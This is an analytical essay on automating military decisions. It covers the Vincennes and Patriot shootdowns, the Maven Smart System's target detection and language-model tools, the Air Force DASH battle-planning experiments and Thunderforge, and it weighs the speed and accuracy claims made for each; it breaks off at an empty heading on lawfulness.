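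The report of an F-14 came from a confusing piece of equipment. Warships send aircraft a radio query called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. The Airbus sent only a Mode III code, which civil and military aircraft both use, and Aegis recorded it correctly throughout. But the identification supervisor also had a separate indicator that picked up replies from one fixed area. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the area covered by the indicator stayed over the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the Mode II reply that he attributed to the Airbus.

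The supposed descent is harder to explain, because the operator who reported it had the correct, rising altitude on his own console. The investigators thought he might have read out the range as the altitude, or fitted the data, under stress, to the attack he expected. The air-warfare officer passed the report to Captain Rogers without checking the readout in front of him. The large screens that Rogers was watching did not show altitude. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the investigators traced one such memory to the wreck, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

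The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any of the mistakes changed the outcome, because without the F-14 label the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the crew was in effect applying a preset rule to shoot down any aircraft that flew towards the ship and didn't answer. The pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

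I find Crist more persuasive on this point, because people with similar data reached a different conclusion. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft harmless, and two of his crew took it for an airliner. But the aircraft wasn't flying at Sides, and Sides wasn't in a gunfight.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. This conclusion is weaker than CSET's statement that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. As Crowe pointed out, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. It supplied the code, course, speed and altitude, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Fogarty found no culpable conduct. He recommended showing altitude on the large screens, looking into a way to make the IFF listening area follow the selected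 track, and studying the effects of stress on crews.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot batteries sent to the invasion of Iraq did well at their main job, defending against ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

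The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft had just begun its descent when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's display showed it heading straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen.

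The computer had matched the Tornado's flight path against criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had. The lack of an IFF reply was another criterion, so when the Patriot crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they were largely repeating the computer's test and learned little new. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit didn't show.

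The battery was poorly placed to make other checks that might have helped. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. It also hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though a transponder without power might not have answered that either. Waiting would probably have worked, since the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found the crew had followed the rules.

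After this, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries under him would then fire automatically. One battery fired, and its missile found no ballistic missile but picked up a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

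The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic system made sense under heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, although that is only about one mistake per 20,000 sorties. A hypothetical classifier that mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real ones. The rate per flight is rough, because some aircraft passed many batteries and others none, but friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even a low error rate could make a large share of engagements mistaken.

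The board called for more operator control, a repair to the encrypted IFF, better links between air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British adopted an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The most drastic change came during the war, when the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That added a check before each shot, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The change left Patriot largely out of action, but luckily Iraq fired no more missiles at it.

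Later the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications. But it lengthened training only slightly, and as of 2017 it still moved people on before they became really proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors kept occurring in tests whenever events did not follow the script. He had warned the Army about these problems in a paper written in 1992. The job may be close to impossible, because crews must stay alert through what one general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

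### Opposite mistakes

People under pressure on the Vincennes misreported correct data from Aegis, and Rogers might have spared the airliner if he had trusted the computer more. The Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted their system's incorrect classification of a Tornado, which they might have spared by trusting the computer less. CSET attributes part of this difference to the Navy training its sailors to make the decisions themselves while the Army favoured the automatic mode.

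A person adds safety only by checking something that the machine or the last person to speak hasn't already assumed, and only if there is time. General advice to trust the machine, or to keep a human in the loop, therefore doesn't help much. The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes could have made such a check by glancing at his console, but the Patriot crew had no comparable source. In both cases silence also counted as a sign of hostility, though the pilot in 1988 was probably listening to other frequencies and the pilot in 2003 had a broken transponder.

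### Deciding before the fight

Patriot's automatic mode is a form of pre-authorization. Sam White (2026), of the US Army War College, argued that much more of warfare is moving toward pre-authorization, and that Boyd's loop is turning into a straight line.

White describes the change in three stages. Computers first merge observing and orienting into "recognition", as when an F-35 combines its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. Forecasting software then also anticipates what the enemy may do next. Finally, when even a quick human decision takes too long, the software predicts a single outcome, gives it a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a threshold. White calls this "predict-act". The commander sets the threshold and other conditions beforehand instead of choosing in the moment.

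White counts Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome as predict-act systems already in service. Iron Dome is a doubtful example if, as *The Washington Times* reported, a person decides on each launch. White's argument also moves rather quickly from predicting missiles to predicting enemy commanders. Air-defence computers predict where a missile will be in a few seconds, which is mostly physics, but a commander can change plans or set a trap. White does warn that opponents could feed false signals to such systems or do something absent from the training data. Two automated forces might also trigger each other's responses.

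White's technical safeguards include "circuit-breakers", filters that alert commanders to possible deception, and default responses that are defensive or hold the system on standby. White also says commanders should demand near-certainty in a murky crisis but accept less in a fast defensive battle. They should have teams try to fool their own systems, and randomly require staff to reconstruct the reasoning behind machine-made plans.

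The F/A-18 case shows that standby can fail as a safeguard. Commanders had already imposed it, but the officer who lifted it didn't understand what would follow. Confidence thresholds have a different weakness. Each score depends on the rate of real threats built into the software, so if engineers tune it for a mass missile attack, its threat scores will be far too high in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

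A reader's comment beneath White's article raises the deeper objection that a fused picture on a visor improves observation but not orientation in Boyd's sense. The confidence score already reflects an orientation, built from training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people settled months or years before. White's safeguards mostly check the system's output rather than those assumptions. The commenter accepts that the safeguards are necessary, but also wants deliberate pauses in which people ask whether a label is a fact or a probability and what single indicator would most change their minds.

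This seems largely right, although White's random audits partly address it. On the Vincennes, the indicator was altitude, and checking it would have taken a second or two. For the Tornado, it was the flight path, which the Patriot crew could have checked only by waiting while a possible missile came at them. Someone would have had to ask the question before the battery deployed, when there was still time to find out which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and to narrow the criteria.

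## The Maven Smart System: automating the search for targets

Targets on the ground are harder to find than aircraft, which stand out on radar against a mostly empty sky. An analyst may have to pick one truck out of hours of video full of other trucks. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and according to CSIS some filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Satellites made the problem worse. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

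In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to have software watch drone video, and put Drew Cukor in charge. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the demonstration that impressed Work. A colleague of Cukor's had paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared.

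The team had software in the field by the end of that year. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that after a week of combat trials, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Manson, however, reports that special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They later got some use out of it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

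Both accounts could be correct, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real objects the software finds or the share of its alerts that are right. If software finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also flags 100 rocks and sheds, it scores 80% on the first measure and 44% on the second.

Google supplied some of the early algorithms, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. That year Cukor began working with Palantir and others on a platform to show the detections alongside other intelligence, and Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. The name Maven also covers the computer-vision models that feed the platform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, took over these models in 2023.

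### From a yellow box to a strike

In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used a version of Maven that drew on 179 data sources, including drones, radar and intercepted signals. Many used incompatible formats, and before Maven, analysts sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Combining the sources in one system probably accounts for much of the time saved, if Cukor was even roughly right that gathering data used to take 97% of the effort.

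A computer-vision model, trained on labelled images, then draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) explains that this is harder for targeting than for general intelligence, because an intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but before a strike it can matter legally and politically whether it is a T-72 or a newer T-90. The model needs many labelled examples of each, as well as images containing neither. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, adds that models go out of date as the enemy modifies or disguises its equipment.

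A person has to confirm the label, but the software makes this very quick. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that pace he could notice that the software had marked a barn by mistake, but he probably couldn't tell that a launcher was a decoy.

The confirmed launcher appears on a live map shared by all users, which also shows friendly forces and information about nearby civilians. Each user's role and security clearance determine what they can see, so allies can work on the same map without getting access to everything.

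DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, publicly demonstrated the next steps. With three mouse clicks, he turned an object on the screen into a detection and moved it into a workflow for action. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

The software also proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. These measures don't reflect who is near the launcher, so the user has to consider that separately. The strike request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, the user views the result through the same sensor feeds and stores the damage assessment in the system.

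Maven automates most of the "find" step of the six-step kill chain, part of the "fix" step, and much of the clerical work in the "target" step. It is formally a decision-support system because people still confirm the target and approve the strike.

### What language models added

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Claude became the model behind Maven's text tools, though the Pentagon has since moved to replace it in a dispute over limits on its use. Analysts can question the system in ordinary English and have it work through documents they upload. Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, which is usually a slow process. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages a day.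 At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people eight hours.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. Defense One (2025) reports that NGA's director similarly wanted AI reasoning to pick out anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons plant that had suddenly become busy.

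This takes the software beyond observation into what Boyd called orientation, where errors are harder to catch. An analyst can check a yellow box against the picture inside it, but if the model concludes that a busy plant means an attack is coming, the analyst has no picture of the enemy's intentions to check that against. Someone has to go back through the evidence, which takes the time the software was supposed to save.

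### Scarlet Dragon

Much of Maven's reputation for speed comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began in 2020. Soldiers practise the whole sequence from finding possible targets to firing on them, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets. Developers revise the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises.

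At first the corps mainly wanted to speed up the "target pass", in which software identifies a possible target and sends it digitally to a shooter, General John Cogbill said in a 2024 speech that MeriTalk covered. An early pass took 12 hours, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*. By August 2024 a pass took less than a minute, Cogbill said in remarks that C4ISRNET reported. These times don't include firing or checking what was hit, because a target pass ends when the shooter receives the data.

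*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the source of the better-known claim that about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 cell of more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The corps cooperated closely with the team and shared data from the system.

Probasco doesn't say whether "performance" means targets per day, minutes per target or something else, and she cites no source for the comparison. Her study was about how the Army managed to develop such software, and she thought details of a system in active use shouldn't be published. Later accounts by CSIS and CSET take the comparison from her, so they don't add independent evidence.

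The corps's achievement depends on which measure of 2003 performance it matched. American forces attacked 156 time-sensitive targets in about a month of fighting that year, or roughly five a day. The corps could have matched that rate with far fewer staff without working unusually fast, but matching the fastest strikes of 2003 would have required speed as well.

The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work either, since the 2003 figure includes people who supported the cell, while the figure of 20 covers only the cell itself. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build the later system, and Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Much of the work had moved to people who label images, train models and keep the software running. Many of them can serve several headquarters at once, so the saving in staff is probably still large, but likely well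 short of a hundredfold.

Practice targets also don't jam radios or put out decoys. Probasco doesn't say how often the 20 people chose the wrong target, though error figures presumably exist, since a contractor was testing the software continuously. The 2003 cell, which she says is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history, is a poor standard for accuracy, given its failed strikes on Iraqi leaders.

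The war in Ukraine tested Maven against a real enemy. From the spring of 2022, the corps used it to find Russian targets and passed their approximate locations to Ukrainian forces, who decided which to hit. Kraus reports that the corps passed on about 70 of these "points of interest" on some days and 267 on the busiest. These figures show that the search worked at scale, but they don't measure how many of the targets were genuine.

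Army leaders want firing units to work much faster and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If a cell of 20 people made all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks.

### Tenfold, then fivefold

The largest published estimates of the speedup come from NGA, which runs the computer-vision side of Maven. An anonymous official there told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying an extract from the book, reports that, according to NGA officials, American forces went from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with language models.

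A headquarters can handle fifty times as many targets a day by working on many at once, even if each target takes as long as before. If collecting and processing both became fifty times faster, the hypothetical 100-minute loop from the first section would still take 31 minutes.

The daily figures make more sense as a measure of how many targets the system can propose. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives Stanley's count of 13,000 targets struck by American forces in Iran over 38 days in 2026, or about 340 a day. That is a very high rate, but less than a tenth of 5,000. Aircraft, bombs and the number of worthwhile targets limit strikes, however quickly software produces a list.

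In Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, NGA's director credits computer vision with helping analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year. This figure is smaller than the agency's tenfold estimate but easier to interpret. The two don't contradict each other, because the 40% figure measures the analysts' work and the tenfold estimate is about targeting. But the smaller figure suggests that people remained a bottleneck after the software arrived.

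### How often the software is right

The best-known accuracy figures come from Manson, who reported in 2024 that the corps' analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In bad conditions, Maven's score fell below 30%. According to Probasco's interviews, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and got developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop, a sensible precaution that depends on someone noticing the drop.

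These figures are out of date. Computer vision has improved a lot since then, and Maven presumably has too, but there seem to be no newer public figures. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the software as telling objects from non-objects with "high accuracy". Pierson considers the technology mature and mentions cases where models outperform people working alone, though she gives no rates. She also complains that American intelligence agencies still do most of their imagery analysis by hand.

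Even the 2024 figures don't show that analysts should have ignored Maven. Suppose 100 vehicles are spread evenly through a day's footage. Suppose the figures mean that the software finds 60% of the vehicles in any footage it scans, and analysts find 84% in any footage they watch. Suppose also that analysts recognise 84% of the vehicles the software has correctly boxed.

| Who looks at what | Vehicles found |
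|---|---|
| Analysts watch a tenth of the footage | 8 |
| Software scans everything; analysts check only its boxes | 50 |
| Analysts watch everything | 84 |
| Software and analysts each search everything | 94 |

When analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the footage, mediocre software helps them find six times as many vehicles. But if they had time to watch everything, checking only the boxes the software draws would make them miss 34 vehicles they would otherwise have found. If the software detects only 30% of vehicles, analysts who check its boxes find just 25. The last row assumes that the software and the analysts miss vehicles independently. Good camouflage hides vehicles from both, so the real figure would probably be lower.

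Pierson wants the software to make the first pass by default, with manual scanning only when there is a reason for it. The table supports this for large areas that nobody would otherwise watch, but much less for a small area where missing a launcher could be disastrous. The table also leaves out false alarms, which matter most to a family whose van looks like a launcher from above. The 60% score for finding real objects doesn't measure how often the software flags vans by mistake.

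### A permanent program

The Pentagon committed to Maven long before anyone published better accuracy figures. It signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg gave officials until the end of September to make Maven a "program of record". That status comes with a dedicated budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, as DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office and promised rigorous testing and clear accountability.

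Probasco told DefenseScoop that permanent status would push the services to organise training and maintenance. But she thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure", and worried that the change might stifle it. A former senior defense official was more concerned about Maven's future role. Until now it had proposed targets for people to review. As a permanent program it could, in theory, become the place where the military does its targeting, which the official called "a big deal".

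Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, Harper reports. In October the Marine Corps, which had already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, opened Maven to every unit. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones. This saves a lot of copying between screens, but a fault or a bad label can also spread further. Growth has also caused a shortage of computing power, because the Pentagon can't use commercial data centers to train models on classified data.

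NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced that NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025. The purchase took six months and involved no competing bids. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that it was among the fastest in the alliance's history. Janes reports that the system became fully operational on 22 June 2026, with clearance for classified networks, and that NATO built and deployed more than 50 applications on it during 2025. Allied staffs can now share a map more easily, but they also depend on the same American company, Palantir.

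It has become harder to tell who in Washington is accountable for the system. The AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office under a presidential order on terminology, removed most of its leaders' names from its website. In November 2026 the Pentagon declined to confirm who was running the Maven program, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). An anonymous source said the director whose appointment had become public in August had already left the post.

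## The US Air Force's DASH experiments: automating the choice of a plan

Maven can rank the aircraft able to reach a launcher, but someone still has to settle the route, escorts, fuel and timing, and compare the resulting plan with alternatives. Military staffs call each proposed plan a course of action. It specifies which forces do what and when. Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing whether software can write courses of action.

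### How a staff chooses a plan

When time allows, the staff of an American headquarters begin with mission analysis, working out what higher command wants, what the enemy could do, which forces are available and what limits apply. They then draft a few courses of action, often three. Under US doctrine, each draft must accomplish the mission, be possible with the forces and time available, be lawful, be worth the likely losses and expense, differ genuinely from the others, and leave no major gaps. Next the staff wargame each draft. One officer plays the enemy and answers every move, while the others note where the plan fails. Finally, they score the drafts on criteria such as speed and risk and recommend one, which the commander can approve, change or reject.

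Software can fill in the scores, but the choice of plan also depends on how the criteria are weighted, which reflects what the commander is willing to risk. Suppose plan A attacks at once and scores 3 for speed and 1 for the safety of the crews, while plan B waits for a jamming aircraft and scores 2 for speed and 3 for safety. With equal weights, B wins by 5 to 4. If speed counts three times as much as safety, A wins by 10 to 9.

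Air battle managers do a much shorter version of this. They direct aircraft from radar planes or ground stations during the fighting, and they have minutes to change the day's plan when something unexpected happens. Even a single bomber may be able to approach a target from several directions, each with its own dangers and its own need for tankers, jamming and intelligence.

### The DASH series

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas, in which companies and Air Force programmers build software for battle managers. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each of the first three experiments automated one. A larger version, called MASH, later combined all three.

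| Experiment | What the software chose | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Possible actions against a target | No figure published | "Seven-fold" faster |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Weapons for a target | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
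| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |
| DASH, July 2026 | Actions against a target and courses of action | No figure published | No figure published |

The first experiment took place in April 2025, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. ExecutiveGov reports that battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the prototypes. They had therefore practised before they tried the software, which may explain some of the gain but is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

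DASH-2 dealt with "match effectors", the choice of the best available weapon for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes programmers sitting beside the battle managers and revising their code after 45-minute simulations. A strike might need two weapons on separate aircraft, an intelligence plane and a data link. The battle managers also had to consider Navy destroyers, Army missile-defence batteries, satellites and cyber operations, which were much less familiar to them. One sergeant said he automatically thought of a reconnaissance plane when he needed to look at something, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

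Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) attributes the figures of 16 minutes and eight seconds to Major General Robert Claude. By those figures, the software was 120 times faster at answering a problem and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said it was only 16 times faster and didn't explain how he measured this. At any of these speeds, the software's running time no longer mattered much.

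Some of the plans wouldn't have worked. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Claude gave the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the heat they home in on. Such weapons are a good choice on a clear day, so to catch the mistake a reviewer has to remember both how the weapon works and what the weather is. Ohlund said the software, after only two weeks of programming, made errors about as often as people did. He added that one correction to a company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

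### Six thousand plans an hour

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A person who spent a minute on each solution would need at least 100 hours to review one company's output. If 70% of that output were valid, about 1,800 solutions would be wrong.

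Nobody would review all 300 plans, because the software ranked its suggestions and a battle manager could look at the top few. Reviewing the top three for each problem would still take the whole hour, at a minute for each of the 60 plans. Ranking can also make the errors worse. Software that does not account for cloud will overrate infrared weapons on a cloudy day and rank those plans higher, so the three that a person sees may be worse than the average of the 300. Looking further down the list may not help, because the same program generated every plan and may have left cloud out of all of them.

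Checking also limits the time saved. If a proper check takes four minutes, a 16-minute task still takes slightly more than four minutes. Even if the software answered instantly, the task would be only four times faster.

The reviewer's ability to spot bad plans also matters. Suppose a reviewer approves every good plan and catches half of the bad ones. If 70% of the software's plans are good, about 18% of the approved plans will still be bad. If the reviewer catches nine bad plans in ten, that falls to about 4%. Software that produces good plans 97% of the time would have a 3% error rate with no reviewer. Better software may therefore prevent more mistakes than extra reviewers would, provided that it stays as accurate in a real war.

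### Why 97% beat 48%

The 97% figure comes from DASH-3, in which battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write complete courses of action. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that evaluators judged 48% of the people's options "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% for the best tool.

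In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund listed several conditions that favoured the software. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them an hour and kept them under stress. One junior airman had no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The people forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools retained everything. The company with the winning tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use.

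The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the overall result for the human crews. The best crew may have scored well above 48% and the weaker tools well below 97%, but the Air Force's accounts don't give those figures or the number of plans behind the 97%. If it was 97 out of 100 independent plans, the tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 99%.

DASH-3 hardly tested how the software handled weather, which had led it into mistakes two months earlier. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people added effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the software would now avoid using infrared weapons in cloud.

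The experiment also covered only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan. If 13 programs each got their step right 97% of the time, and nobody caught the errors, only 67% of plans would be free of errors. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

The result is still hard to dismiss, because wars do produce unfamiliar problems, tired staff and too much to read, and an air force can prepare much of its data in advance. But it also raises doubts about human review. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programs, wants to keep each use of AI narrow enough that operators know roughly what a good answer looks like. Yet people whose own plans were valid less than half the time may not recognise a bad one. Spotting a flaw is often easier than avoiding it, however, and Lieutenant Ashley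 Nguyen, one of the participants, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests that she saw things to correct. The organisers could test how well battle managers review the software's plans by planting errors in them and counting how many are caught.

### Joining the steps together

In May 2026, MASH joined three programs. The first recommended actions against a target, the second matched weapons to each action, and the third added the supporting forces needed during the mission. Different companies wrote the programs, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) explains that software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them. Joining the programs also lets an error in one affect the next. If the first program mistakes a decoy for a real radar and recommends jamming it, the second may assign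 a suitable jammer to the decoy.

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) gives the only published result, an estimate by Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager. A single task had taken Sochia's team 50 minutes to an hour the week before. With the software, the team finished five or six in the same time. The team had a week's practice by then, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysts were still working through the data. The fivefold gain is a more useful figure than the 400-fold one because it counts tasks that people completed.

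It probably leaves out the step of getting permission. An air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, so Ohlund wants the software to prepare a list of options for a commander who does. That commander may be asleep, in a meeting, or looking at lists from several other teams.

Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) describes the next DASH, held in July 2026. A Space Force member led the crew, the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, and the organisers used game theory to set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These changes make the test more realistic but harder to score, because two sound plans may accept different risks and only the commander can say which risk is worth taking.

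### Can software orient?

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that software cannot take over this kind of judgment, and that relying on software throughout command makes people more important. He starts from orientation, which Boyd thought depended on experience and culture. Machine-learning systems instead find patterns in past data. Johnson thinks war is a poor source of these patterns because enemies react and change the rules, and small events can have very large effects. In a new situation, people can look for the explanation that best fits the evidence. They can also weigh questions that have no technical answer, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives.

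Johnson doubts that confining the software to small tactical jobs would contain its effects, because tactical actions can have strategic consequences. The division between a machine's analysis and a person's judgment also blurs in practice, partly because of automation bias.

DASH-3 is evidence against part of this argument. Johnson credits human intuition with quick, effective judgment under stress in new situations, but stressed people with unfamiliar problems did much worse than the best software. Johnson could fairly answer that the problems were new only to the participants. The organisers had put the relevant facts, including each weapon's chance of success, into 20 pages, some of which would be wrong in a war. None of the accounts mentions an opponent trying to fool the tools.

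The case of the infrared missiles in DASH-2 fits Johnson's view better, since the software lacked context that a good weapons officer would supply without thinking. But Johnson calls the technical failings of such systems structural and impossible to patch, whereas a single change would have fixed most of one company's errors in DASH-2. People still had to find the fault, and the next one may involve something nobody has thought of. Johnson wrote a few months before ChatGPT was released. Language models can now read a commander's intent in ordinary prose and suggest explanations for odd evidence, so it is now hard to argue that software cannot orient at all.

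Johnson's doubts about confining software to tactical jobs have held up better. The 97% score wasn't designed to measure whether a plan could start a fight the government wanted to avoid. Surrounding a drifting ship with fighters, for example, could be a viable and tactically valid way to protect it and still start a fight with a neighbouring country.

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is meant for large plans that occupy a regional command for much longer than the minutes or hours the DASH tools plan ahead. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project with Anduril and Microsoft (Breaking Defense, *AI for war plans*, 2025). Thunderforge combines Microsoft's language models and Anduril's Lattice software with Scale AI's agents, according to DefenseScoop (2025). An agent is a language model that can carry out a series of steps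 by itself, using tools such as databases and simulators.

The first users of Thunderforge were European Command and Indo-Pacific Command. China, Indo-Pacific Command's main potential opponent, has also made AI in military planning a national priority. Indo-Pacific Command prepared to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

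Thunderforge is supposed to draft plans and orders and wargame courses of action automatically. The wargaming may prove more valuable than the drafting. Specialists usually need weeks to build a simulation, and agents can reportedly do it in hours, which would let a staff test many more than three drafts. But if one language model both writes the plan and plays the enemy, the simulated enemy may be based on the same assumptions as the plan and never do anything surprising.

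The main performance figure comes from the vendor's publicity. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book, reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with equal or better quality. It attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization." Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, presents this as a 36% cut in total planning time, but mission analysis is only the first stage. If that stage takes a third of the total, the whole plan takes about 12% less time.

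### Would the plans be lawful?

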